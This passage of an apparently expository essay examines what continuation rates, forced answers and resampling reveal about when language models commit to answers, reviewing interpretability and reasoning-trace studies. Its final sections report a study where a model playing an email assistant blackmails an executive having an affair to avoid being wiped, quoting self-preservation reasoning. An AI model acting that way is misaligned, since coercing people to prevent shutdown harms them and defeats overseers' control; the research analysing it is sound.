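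Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a related source, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An ideal predictor of this source passes through 36 belief states as it infers where the source is in the cycle, each a different set of probabilities for the source's hidden position. Many of these states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the belief states and compared the distances between pairs of states. The distances in the transformer closely matched those between the ideal belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less well, with an R² of 0.31.

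The pattern appeared only in the combined activations of all the layers. The final layer had lost part of it, which makes sense because only the next symbol matters there. This is good evidence that a network can hold distinctions that the rate for the next symbol does not reveal, though it comes from a small transformer and an artificial source. It also suggests that the transformer had computed these distinctions before they affected its predictions, and rates don't provide evidence about that timing.

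### Two older versions of the problem

Psychologists faced the same difficulty in the 1970s, when they disagreed about mental imagery. Some held that people store visual images in a picture-like format, and others that people store them as propositions, which are abstract statements about what is where. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour alone could not decide between these views, because an experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that operate on it. A change in one can make up for a change in the other.

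Anderson's proof divides a mental task into three operations. An encoding E turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, a transformation T changes the representation, and a decoding D turns the result into a response. Suppose that f translates every state of the first representation into a different state of the second, and that f⁻¹ translates back. A rival theory can then use

E\* = f·E, T\* = f·T·f⁻¹, D\* = D·f⁻¹

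where the operation on the right happens first. Each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, so D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) equals D(T(E(S))) for every stimulus. The proof requires the second representation to preserve every distinction that the first one makes. It also requires both translations to be computable.

In his example, experimenters show people a tilted letter and ask whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. In a picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates it in small steps until the letter is upright. In a propositional theory, the mind holds a list of lines, lengths and angles, and changes the letter's recorded angle in equally small steps. Both theories predict the same answers and response times.

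Engineers can similarly multiply the activations that pass between two layers of a language model by an invertible matrix and build the inverse into the next layer. The activations change, but the output stays the same. It is debatable whether this counts as a different mechanism, since the second network goes through the same steps in another notation. Anderson himself sympathized with the view that the distinction becomes almost meaningless when the operations correspond so closely. The lookup table does not carry at all, so it is the stronger example for the argument about rates.

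Frederick Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that Anderson's theorem does not support the conclusions Anderson drew from it, and listed five fallacies in the argument. Anderson himself thought that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice between equivalent theories, and that decisive physiological data could settle it, though he considered such data unlikely. He also stressed that most theories fail to fit the behaviour at all. Refuting one theory refutes all its equivalents, so experiments can still rule out many theories.

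In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that holds conversations. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

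*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The argument about continuation rates does not depend on who is right, because it concerns how a network produces text, not whether the network counts as intelligent. Searching through stored conversations is a different process from composing a reply.

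### Several explanations of one network

Anderson hoped for physiological data. The equivalent is easier to get from a language model than from a brain, because a researcher who has the weights can read and change every activation. But Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that internal evidence can also fit many explanations. They asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the algorithms inside trained networks, identify a single explanation.

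The study used networks small enough to search exhaustively, trained on functions whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

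In one search, Méloux and colleagues tried every way of removing neurons and connections from the network, and found 85 sub-networks, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with the neurons feeding into it. Each circuit had 536 valid readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

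The other search started with two algorithms, each a formula for XOR, and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate results. Each test changed the values of those neurons and checked whether the output changed exactly as the formula predicted. The search found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each formula, so even this causal test did not show which formula the network was using.

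As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one valid reading of its circuits. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts include the same algorithm found in different places, so the 45,000 explanations represent fewer than 45,000 distinct algorithms. A network can also contain several circuits that do the same job, and running each one by itself does not show which ones the intact network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also check what the parts outside a circuit contribute. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. They accept that language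 models differ drastically from their tiny networks, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Continuation rates can test only behavioural faithfulness. The XOR results suggest that showing explanatory faithfulness takes more than one successful internal test.

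Researchers who have internal evidence still need behavioural evidence. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that one internal state can fit both a belief and a working assumption. They argue that researchers can tell these apart only by seeing how the system behaves when the evidence changes and when the practical stakes change. Testing a probe on a fixed set of sentences would not reveal the difference.

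### How far training, size and generalisation narrow the candidates

One objection to the argument is that training doesn't choose at random among all the networks that would behave alike. It favours some mechanisms, so an evaluator who knows how a model was trained can often make a reasonable guess. This is a fair point, but it brings in evidence other than the rates. If two mechanisms M₁ and M₂ predict exactly the same rates, observing the rates leaves their relative probability unchanged:

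P(M₁ | rates) / P(M₂ | rates) = P(M₁) / P(M₂)

Any preference for M₁ has to come from the right-hand side, for example from what researchers have found inside similar networks.

Their findings only partly support the objection. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) look at sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that small and medium versions of GPT-2 use one circuit for this, while the Pythia models, another family, use a different one at every size. Sun and Toneva used the models' internal representations to measure how hard it is to tell two models' mechanisms apart, with higher scores meaning the mechanisms are more alike. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. So training does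 seem to favour particular mechanisms, but the favoured mechanism can differ between families. An evaluator who saw both families complete the sentence correctly and assumed that Pythia uses GPT-2's circuit would be wrong.

Another objection is that lookup tables are too large to be serious candidates. In the version Block considers, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, so the machine would have to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. His main reply is that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That reply doesn't help with an actual language model, where the objection does rule out a complete table. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prefixes of just 20 tokens, and no network has enough weights to store an answer for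 each.

But the objection relies on the network's size, which is not a continuation rate. Block similarly argues that anyone who amends the definition to exclude machines that need an explosive amount of search has added a condition on internal processing, and so has conceded that behaviour alone isn't enough. The objection also doesn't rule out smaller tables. The 10,000 sums in the earlier example would fit easily into a language model, alongside general rules for other tasks. Block imagines a hybrid machine with a fairly small number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks for everything else. For a real model, the useful question is which parts of its behaviour come from storage and which from rules.

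Generalisation helps answer that question. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a model that correctly adds randomly chosen pairs can't have stored all the answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that a network can succeed on unseen data only by picking up regularities, and that this leaves internal structure that a shorter description can capture. The XOR study directly tests whether learning more tasks leaves fewer candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on one to six logic gates at once. The number of valid explanations fell significantly from one gate to four, with no significant change after that.

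However, testing whether networks generalise can't distinguish between two rules that both generalise. Sun and Toneva also studied the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list first and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 transformers from each. All 600 were more than 96% accurate, so a high score on new lists would not show whether a network sorts or counts. The comparison of internal representations did show a difference, with an average score of 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. This was an easier case than a language model trained on ordinary text, because Sun and Toneva knew which algorithm they had built into each network.

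## Whether a high continuation rate shows that the model has decided

Saying that a model has decided on an answer can mean three things, and the continuation rate measures only the first and weakest. The first is outcome determinacy, which means that the continuation rate for one outcome is close to 1. The second is a stable forced answer, which means that the model gives the same answer whether an evaluator cuts its reasoning short and makes it answer now or does so at any later point in the response. The third is an internal decision, which is a state inside the network that represents an outcome and causally steers later output towards it.

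A model can reach the same answer in nearly every continuation even if its answers vary when it is forced to answer early. For example, a model that can write out its working may multiply 4,817 by 362 and reach 1,743,754 in 99% of continuations. If the evaluator forces an answer before the working begins, the model may give a different wrong number each time. The outcome is nearly certain because the model will calculate reliably, which doesn't require it to hold the answer in advance. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports a mild version of this with addition. On 291 problems, the final version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct was right 6.2 percentage points more often when it wrote out its reasoning than when it gave only the answer.

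A stable forced answer can also occur without an internal decision. Suppose a model writes "total = 48", then several sentences about something else, and then whether the total is even. If it were forced to answer that question at any point after "48", it would answer "yes". But the forcing text is new input, and the network may compute that 48 is even only when it processes that text. In that case, the model had no representation of "yes" while it wrote the sentences in between, so no such representation could have influenced them.

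A model can also have made an internal decision without having a high continuation rate. In the steering network described earlier, a representation of "yes" influenced every sentence, but the rate of "yes" fell to 0.45 after a first sentence that favoured "no".

### The secret-number game

An evaluator asks a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Some turns later, the evaluator asks which number it chose, and the model answers "7". Shkolnikov (2026) uses this game in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* to show why an answer that sounds like a report of an earlier choice need not be one.

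Suppose the evaluator plays the game 100 times with the same text up to the final question, and the model answers "7" in 35 runs, "3" in 20 and other numbers in the rest. Identical text produces identical network states, so the model cannot have already chosen 7 in one run and 3 in another before the final question was answered. Shkolnikov calls the error of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed "deferred commitment".

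The differing answers rule out a shared state that represents 7 and reliably fixes the reported number, because nearly every run would then have ended in 7. The state after "DONE" may still favour 7 in every run, which would explain why 7 came up in 35 runs instead of about 10.

Unanimous answers would be harder to interpret. If all 100 runs ended in 7, the network might have settled on 7 when it processed the instruction to choose, or only when it processed the question. The question adds text and so produces a new state. A useful comparison is to ask the model to pick a number without mentioning an earlier choice. If 7 is just as common then, the answers are no evidence that the instruction to choose in secret had any effect. Shkolnikov's design includes such a condition.

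He tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with a list of ten numbered options. His program wrote "DONE" and the yes-or-no answers to five follow-up questions, so the models generated none of the text before the final question. He then recorded the probability they gave each option. When the models had only the instruction to choose, their answers were spread over the ten options. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. In another version, he used the sampling rule to pick an option and wrote it into the conversation, and later answers followed it in about 99% of branches. So these models can reliably keep to a choice once it is in the text.

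The same experiment offers another explanation for a finding by Luo and colleagues, who had asked models about a secret choice at several points in a game. The answers changed over time, and they interpreted this as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov saw similar changes when no choice was in the text, and almost none when the prompt stated one. The changing answers may therefore come from a fresh draw at each question, with no earlier belief to drift. He also asked the models to explain their choices. The explanations followed whichever option the sampling rule had picked, so a plausible reason isn't evidence of an earlier choice either. (He describes three further errors, which concern deception and come up in a later section.)

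Word games raise the same problem. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a version of Twenty Questions in which the model picks a secret word and loses as soon as it contradicts an earlier answer. A model could win without choosing a word, as long as each answer leaves at least one word possible. When only one word remains, the model can deduce it from the conversation.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) uses a more direct test. The model privately chooses a word and hosts the game. At a fork in the game, the evaluator asks whether the secret word is a particular candidate and, in a separate prompt, asks the model to reveal the word. Suppose the letters so far are "_ake" and the candidates are "cake", "lake" and "make". If the host had fixed on "lake", it would say yes to "lake" and no to the others. If the model says yes to "cake" in half the branches and to "lake" in the other half, neither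 word was fixed at the fork. If it says yes only to "lake", the state at the fork favours "lake" when the question is asked. But the network might be finding the best fit for the pattern only then, in which case every other game with the same text would also favour "lake".

### When the model can reason in private first

The argument about identical states holds only if the whole text is identical, including any text that the evaluator can't see. Suppose the model writes hidden reasoning before "DONE", which includes "I'll take 7" in one run and "I'll take 3" in another. The visible replies match, but the full texts differ, so the states differ too. Each run can then contain its own choice, and an evaluator who sees only "DONE" can't rule this out. The 99% figure above suggests that a model would usually keep to such a choice while the reasoning stays in its context.

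If the system deletes the hidden reasoning before the next turn and recomputes the activations from the remaining text, all runs with the same visible text return to the same state. A choice made in the hidden reasoning is then lost unless the visible text reflects it.

An evaluator who can save the full context after "DONE" can test whether each run has its own choice by asking for the number several times from each saved context. If each run does, and the choices are spread evenly over ten numbers, two answers from the same run will almost always agree, while two from different runs will agree about one time in ten. If not, answers from the same run will agree no more often than answers from different runs. This test would also detect a choice that affects the answers but isn't openly stated in the hidden reasoning.

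### Forced answers and finite-answer commitment

Forced answers can track a model's preference through a response before it finishes. Zhang and colleagues turned this into an exact measure for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. In their main task, the model judges whether the sum of four numbers is even, writing five lines that end with a verdict.

For a prefix x and a possible next piece of text y, the log-probability that the model writes exactly y is

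S(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of y. The method compares the text that gives a "yes" verdict with the text that gives a "no" verdict:

δ(x) = S(yes | x) − S(no | x)

If several wordings count as "yes", we add their probabilities before taking the logarithm. "Yes" gets 1 / (1 + e^(−δ)) of the two answers' combined probability, so δ = 0 means an even split and δ = 2 means about 88% for "yes".

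The commitment time is the first token at which δ favours the model's eventual answer by at least 2, with δ never favouring the other answer between then and the verdict. The lead is the number of tokens between the commitment time and the point where a parser can read the verdict.

The responses came from greedy decoding, so a definition based on greedy reruns would count every response as committed from its first token. The score δ avoids this because it uses the model's probabilities at each point.

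The main test covered 352 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues then repeated it with templates that controlled the format more tightly.

| Task | Mean lead in main test (tokens) | Mean lead in stricter test (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| The same, with different wording and line labels | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| The same, answering "affirmative" or "negative" | 17.2 | 4.2 |
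| Is one sum larger than another? | 31.1 | 13.7 |

A positive lead is partly a result of how the lead is defined. Just before the verdict, greedy decoding will write the more probable answer, so the last score nearly always agrees with it. Even if the sign of δ were a coin toss at every token, the final run of one sign would last two tokens on average. The leads in the main test are much longer, although the medians for the three versions of the even-sum task were only 9 or 10 tokens. A lead of three or four tokens is roughly the length of the words that introduce the verdict. By then the model has probably written "even" or "odd" on the previous line, so the text already comes close to stating the answer.

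Early values of δ were often large but predicted the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that stops as soon as |δ| is at least 2 and the last three available signs of δ agree. On the three versions of the even-sum task, the rule usually stopped near the start and predicted the final answer only 51% to 52% of the time, although the model eventually answered every question correctly. In the original version, δ changed sign about four times per response. Rules tuned on other responses predicted at least 96% of the answers to these questions in the stricter test, but none stopped before the response was 65% complete.

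An early score can mislead partly because it compares two pieces of text that the model would hardly ever write at that point. Suppose that in the middle of the first line, the "yes" verdict has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the "no" verdict 10⁻¹⁰. Then δ is 2.3, which passes the threshold, even though the model would almost certainly continue with the sum. The continuation rate avoids this problem because it lets the model finish its working.

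The score also tracks what the model will answer, whether or not the answer is right. In the main test of the comparison task, the model got 10 of 64 questions wrong. In 8 of these, the score settled on the wrong answer before the verdict, by about 19 tokens on average.

None of this establishes that the model has made an internal decision. In the steering experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues shifted δ without reliably changing the answer, but the shifts were too small to settle the question. Even the strongest setting moved δ by an average of only 0.12 in the intended direction, while δ was on average 2.58 away from zero, about twenty times as far.

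### The belief-action gap

In the even-sum task, the answer follows directly from the written working. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines longer reasoning about actions. The model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a small text-based grid world. At each step, it saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and moved left, right, up or down.

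The gap in their title compares the model's action with the best action according to its estimated beliefs. They estimated the beliefs by training probes to read the agent's position and the state of the key and door from the activations. They estimated how much the model valued each position from the moves it made. If b(s) is the estimated probability that the agent is in situation s, V(s, a) is the estimated value of where action a leads from there, and a\* is the action the model took, then

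gap = maxₐ Σₛ b(s) · V(s, a) − Σₛ b(s) · V(s, a\*)

Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 to cell A and 0.2 to cell B. Moving right is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, while moving up is worth 0.5 from either. The expected value is therefore 0.8 for moving right and 0.5 for moving up. If the model moves up, the gap is 0.3.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the researchers forced an action before any reasoning and 0.27 after the model had reasoned. But the probes identified the agent's exact position less often after reasoning, in 13% of held-out cases compared with 35% before, so the smaller gap didn't come from more accurate information about the grid in the activations the probes read. Both estimates are rough. The value model predicted only 45% of the held-out actions after reasoning, with four to choose from, so part of the gap may come from errors in the estimates.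 Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model moved into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly said that the way was blocked, so a model can evidently have the relevant information without acting on it.

To see when a preference formed, they forced an action at up to 80 points in the reasoning behind each of 1,276 decisions, or 98,310 points in all. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which the most probable forced action never changed. On average, the preferred action changed six times before commitment. At the median commitment point, 50.6% of the reasoning was still to come.

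The second half of the reasoning may still have made a difference. The commitment point is identified by looking back over a single finished response, so by definition the preferred action did not change after it in that response. Fresh continuations from the same point might have ended in other actions, and only resampling would show how often. The forced action can also settle after the text has discussed it. In 63% of decisions, the model had mentioned some action as a possible move before the commitment point.

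Okcu and colleagues also report that when the forced probability of the action the model eventually took was above 0.9, the chance of at least one later switch was 0.089. Calculating this figure requires hindsight, because nobody watching the reasoning as it unfolds knows which action the model will eventually take. Suppose, hypothetically, that some action has a probability above 0.9 at 100 points, and that it is the eventual action at 90 of them. A later switch will follow about 8 of those 90 points. One will also follow each of the other 10, because the model ends up taking a different action. The overall rate is then about 18%, twice the reported figure. The chance of a later switch after a confident reading is higher than 0.089 unless every such reading favours the eventual action.

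Even at points where the eventual action had a forced probability of at least 0.95, adding one sentence claiming that the second-choice action was correct switched the forced action in 62.5% of cases. Steering the activations towards a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same as steering in a random direction. Okcu and colleagues accept that other edits might work better, but they have not found a state that both represents the chosen action and controls it.

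### Letting the model finish

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, sampled free continuations instead of forcing answers, so their measure is much closer to the continuation rate. For sixteen models and four sets of maths and science questions, they took one reasoned response to each question and sampled 16 continuations every 16 tokens to see how often each answer came up. They counted a response as committed from the first point after which one answer kept at least 80% of the continuations until the end.

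This method can distinguish responses whose endings look alike. In an "escape", the correct answer is the most common one at first but not at the end. In a "rescue", the correct answer becomes the most common one along the way. In a "stochastic miss", the correct answer is the most common one at the end, but the response gives a wrong answer. That wrong answer came from an unlikely draw, so it would be misleading to say that the model had settled on it.

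With only 16 continuations per point, noise affects the measured commitment time. An answer needs 13 of the 16 to stay above the threshold. If its true rate is 0.9, it will get 12 or fewer about 7% of the time. If the rate stays at 0.9 for ten points in a row, there is about an even chance that at least one estimate falls below the threshold, which makes commitment appear to come later than it did. Responses that never meet the criterion have no commitment time, and Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues leave them out of the averages.

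They also found that raising the temperature delayed commitment. At a higher temperature, continuations are more likely to leave the usual path, so one answer takes longer to reach 80%. Such a delay doesn't require any internal decision to happen later.

### How far a rate of 0.9 can fall

Suppose the continuation rate after a prefix is exactly 0.9, and the model writes one more continuation freely. The rate may still fall to 0.5 or below along the way, but the martingale property limits the chance h of this happening. Once the rate falls that far, the continuation has at least a 0.5 chance of missing the target. These continuations therefore contribute at least h/2 to the overall chance of a miss. That overall chance is 0.1, so h is at most 0.2.

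For any lower level b, the same reasoning gives

h ≤ (1 − q) / (1 − b)

A text can reach this limit. Suppose the next sentence makes the outcome certain in 80% of continuations and lowers its rate to 0.5 in the other 20%. The starting rate is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. So even a rate of 0.9 can fall to 0.5 in one continuation out of five. From a starting rate of 0.99, such a fall can happen in at most 2% of continuations.

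The limit follows from arithmetic, so it applies to every network, whatever happens inside it, provided the model continues under the same sampling rule and the text isn't edited. A high rate that stays high in most continuations is therefore no evidence that the model has decided. The limit doesn't apply to forced answers, because their probabilities can drift on average as the response goes on.

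Such reversals look rarer if we count only the continuations that hit the target. At most half of the continuations that fall to 0.5 or below go on to hit it, and these make up at most 10% of all continuations. Since 90% of all continuations hit the target, at most 11% of the successful ones can have fallen that far.

### Following only the runs that succeed

An earlier example showed that the average rate rises along transcripts that end in a hit. This happens even when the starting point is completely balanced. Suppose the rate is 0.5, and the next sentence moves it to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance. Over all runs, the average stays at 0.5. But 80% of the runs at 0.8 succeed, compared with 20% of the runs at 0.2, so four in five successful runs went through 0.8. The average among successful runs is therefore

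0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The rise from 0.50 to 0.68 requires no internal decision, and it can appear even if the evaluator keeps every run. Suppose the target is "yes", the only other answer is "no", and a chart shows the rate of whichever answer each run eventually gives. For runs that end in "no", the chart shows the rate of "no", which also averages 0.68 after the sentence. Measuring each run by its own final answer therefore has the same effect as discarding the runs that end in "no".

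Okcu and colleagues plot a curve of this kind, in which the forced probability of the eventual action rises from an average of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Some rise is expected because the curve follows the action the model eventually took, but if a random draw at the very end had settled each action, the curve would have stayed low until then. The earlier rise shows that the forced preference usually moved towards the eventual action well before the reasoning ended. It doesn't show whether the written reasoning caused this change or whether the network already represented the action and wrote reasoning to fit it.

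## What editing the prefix and resampling shows about causes

To test whether written reasoning causes an answer, an evaluator can change one piece of the text, keep everything before it, and sample new continuations.

### Forking tokens

Bigelow and colleagues tried this in 2024 with single tokens. Their forking-token hypothesis is that swapping one token for another the model could easily have written sometimes leads to a very different outcome. They tested GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks, branching on likely next tokens as in *Forking Fast* and sampling 30 continuations per branch.

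In the trivia question about the actress, writing "Mia" or "Robin" at the 34th token led to completely different sets of final answers. One of the much less obvious forks was in an arithmetic problem, where the most common answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by". Other forks were hardly surprising because the token began the answer itself. In a physics question, the distribution of answers collapsed when the model wrote the first digit of 9.8. The digit 9 had a probability of 54%, and 8, which begins another option, had 29%.

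A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses on a task about the last letters of names, 43% on exam questions, 27% on school maths problems and none on a coin-flip puzzle. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually plan somewhat before they speak, while language models may decide what to say as they go. Forks support part of this view because, as with the secret number, differing answers show that the earlier network state did not reliably fix the outcome, though it may have favoured one. The network may still form a plan after the fork and follow it.

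### Why the comparison is causal

Comparing transcripts that contain a sentence with transcripts that don't can be misleading about the sentence's effect. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model that decides whether to interview job candidates. When the model writes "Therefore, the answer is no", it goes on to answer "no" 99% of the time. Yet the sentence has very little effect, because the earlier text had already made that answer nearly certain.

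Fixing the prefix x removes this problem. All runs then share the same network state before the next sentence, so nothing earlier can explain a difference between runs that continue with sentence s and runs that continue with s′. It also doesn't matter whether the model wrote the sentence or the evaluator pasted it in. The difference between q(xs) and q(xs′) is therefore the causal effect of having s rather than s′ at that point.

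The choice of comparison matters a lot. An evaluator might compare the rate after s with the rate just before it, but many continuations of x will contain s anyway. If the model writes s with probability π, and the rate averages r when it writes something else, then

q(xs) − q(x) = (1 − π) · (q(xs) − r)

Suppose the model writes the sentence with probability π = 0.9, and the rate is 0.80 with the sentence and 0.30 without it. The rate before the sentence is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75. Adding the sentence raises the rate by only 0.05, but replacing it would lower the rate by 0.50.

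### The importance of a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, deal with this by leaving out replacements that mean much the same as the original. They sample 100 continuations from just before a sentence and another 100 from just after it. From the first set, they keep only those that begin with a sentence dissimilar to the original, which they determine by converting the sentences to vectors and comparing them. They then measure how much the distributions of final answers differ between the two sets.

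Their measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(a) is the probability of answer a after the replacement and Q(a) its probability with the original sentence, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) · log(P(a) / Q(a))

The KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. If the rate of "yes" falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and the only other answer is "no", the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020 with natural logarithms. The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a sentence made an answer more or less likely.

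Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using ten difficult maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect response to each problem, and the responses averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", had the most influence on the final answer, while sentences that carried out calculations had less.

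Forced answers gave a different ranking, with calculations at the top. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts towards 20, which is wrong, because it counts four binary digits for each base-16 digit and overlooks a leading zero. Its 13th sentence is a plan to convert the number to decimal, which makes the later calculation likely and sharply raises the rate of the correct answer, 19. Forcing an answer at that point misses the increase because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

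### Keeping an idea out of the text

Replacing one sentence may have little effect if the model makes the same point again later. *Thought Branches* addresses this in a study of blackmail. The prompt casts the model as Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that the company will wipe it at 5 pm, that only the new technology chief, Kyle Johnson, can prevent this, and that Johnson is having an affair.

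Macar and colleagues tested four reasoning models: two from the Qwen family, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. For each, they collected 20 reasoning traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Another language model sorted the endings into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The researchers also labelled each sentence by its function. For example, "My primary goal is survival" counts as self-preservation, and noticing that the affair gives Alex power over Kyle counts as identifying leverage.

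A sentence's resilience score is the number of rounds of replacement its idea survives. In each round, the program replaces the sentence, continues the text, and looks for the later sentence closest in meaning to the original. If that sentence is similar enough, the program replaces it in the next round. Self-preservation sentences had the lowest scores in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

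Finally, they compared the outcomes when the original sentence was kept with the outcomes when its idea had disappeared completely from the continuation. For self-preservation sentences, the KL divergence between the two was only about 0.001 to 0.003. It was larger for sentences that formed a plan. Under the simpler measure, which ignores whether an idea returns, every kind of sentence had appeared about equally important.

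For a blackmail rate near 0.60, divergences of 0.001 to 0.003 correspond to shifts of about two to four percentage points. If two outcomes are equally likely, two samples of 100 continuations will have an average divergence of about 0.01 by chance. An average divergence can be lower if nearly all continuations end the same way, or if the calculation pools or smooths the counts. But values as small as 0.001 to 0.003 are better read as no detectable effect than as precise measurements.

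The measured effect of an idea also depends on how an evaluator gets continuations without it. Suppose half of the continuations restate a blackmail plan after its removal. Discarding them leaves the runs that were already less likely to end in blackmail, which makes the plan look more influential than it is. Going back to the restated plan and replacing it avoids much of this bias. Macar and colleagues do this, but they also keep only the continuations in which no similar sentence remains, so some selection bias is possible. It probably exaggerates the importance of plans, since a model that blackmails will usually have written one. This matters less for self-preservation, where they found almost no effect.

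### From the sentence to the motive

Macar and colleagues conclude that their result challenges the hypothesis that self-preservation drives the blackmail. This conclusion requires inferring the effect of a motive to survive from the effect of a sentence about survival.

The prompt can influence the model's behavior even when the sentence "I must survive" is removed. It still contains several emails about the shutdown and an instruction to consider what the model's situation implies for "your ability to continue pursuing your goals". Suppose a model blackmails in 60% of continuations whether or not it writes the sentence, but in only 5% if the emails do not mention a shutdown. Then the sentence has no effect on the blackmail rate, while the threat of shutdown raises it by 55 percentage points. An experiment on the motive would therefore have to vary the threat as well as the reasoning. Even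 that would leave open how to interpret the result, which a later section discusses.

Several sentences may also have the same effect. The procedure keeps the idea out of the text from the edited sentence onwards, but an earlier sentence such as "My primary goal is survival" stays in the prefix. Suppose the blackmail rate is 0.8 when the text contains at least one such sentence and 0.2 when it contains none. In a trace with two, removing only one has no effect, while removing both lowers the rate by 0.6. Bogdan and colleagues say their analysis does not fully handle this kind of redundancy.

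The categories also overlap. One example of a plan in *Thought Branches* is to threaten Kyle with exposure "unless he cancels the wipe". That sentence states a method and also an aim, which is to prevent the shutdown, so the influence of plan sentences could include the influence of the aims they contain.

Replacements add their own content, and its effects can cancel out. If half of them express ethical doubts and lower the blackmail rate by 0.1, while the other half mention the affair and raise it by 0.1, the average effect is zero. The removed sentence could still make a difference compared with either kind of replacement.

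Macar and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the result a null finding, not definitive evidence, and note that the text may not match what the network represents internally. They also inserted self-preservation sentences into the reasoning and again found effects close to zero. They argue for a stronger conclusion on the grounds that a model can't do all the computation for a complex problem in a single forward pass, so it has to write down its goals and intermediate conclusions. If writing about survival does not change what the model does, that is some evidence that survival matters little to the outcome.

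This is a fair argument for goals that the model has to work out in writing. It is weaker in this scenario, where the prompt states the threat outright and leaves little to work out. The experiment does count against the common practice of quoting a sentence like "My survival takes precedence" from a transcript as the reason for what the model did next. Macar and colleagues also suggest that these sentences are after-the-fact rationalisations. A near-zero effect fits that, but a sentence can also have no effect when the model wrote it before anything had settled the outcome.

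### Moving reasoning to a prompt without its hint

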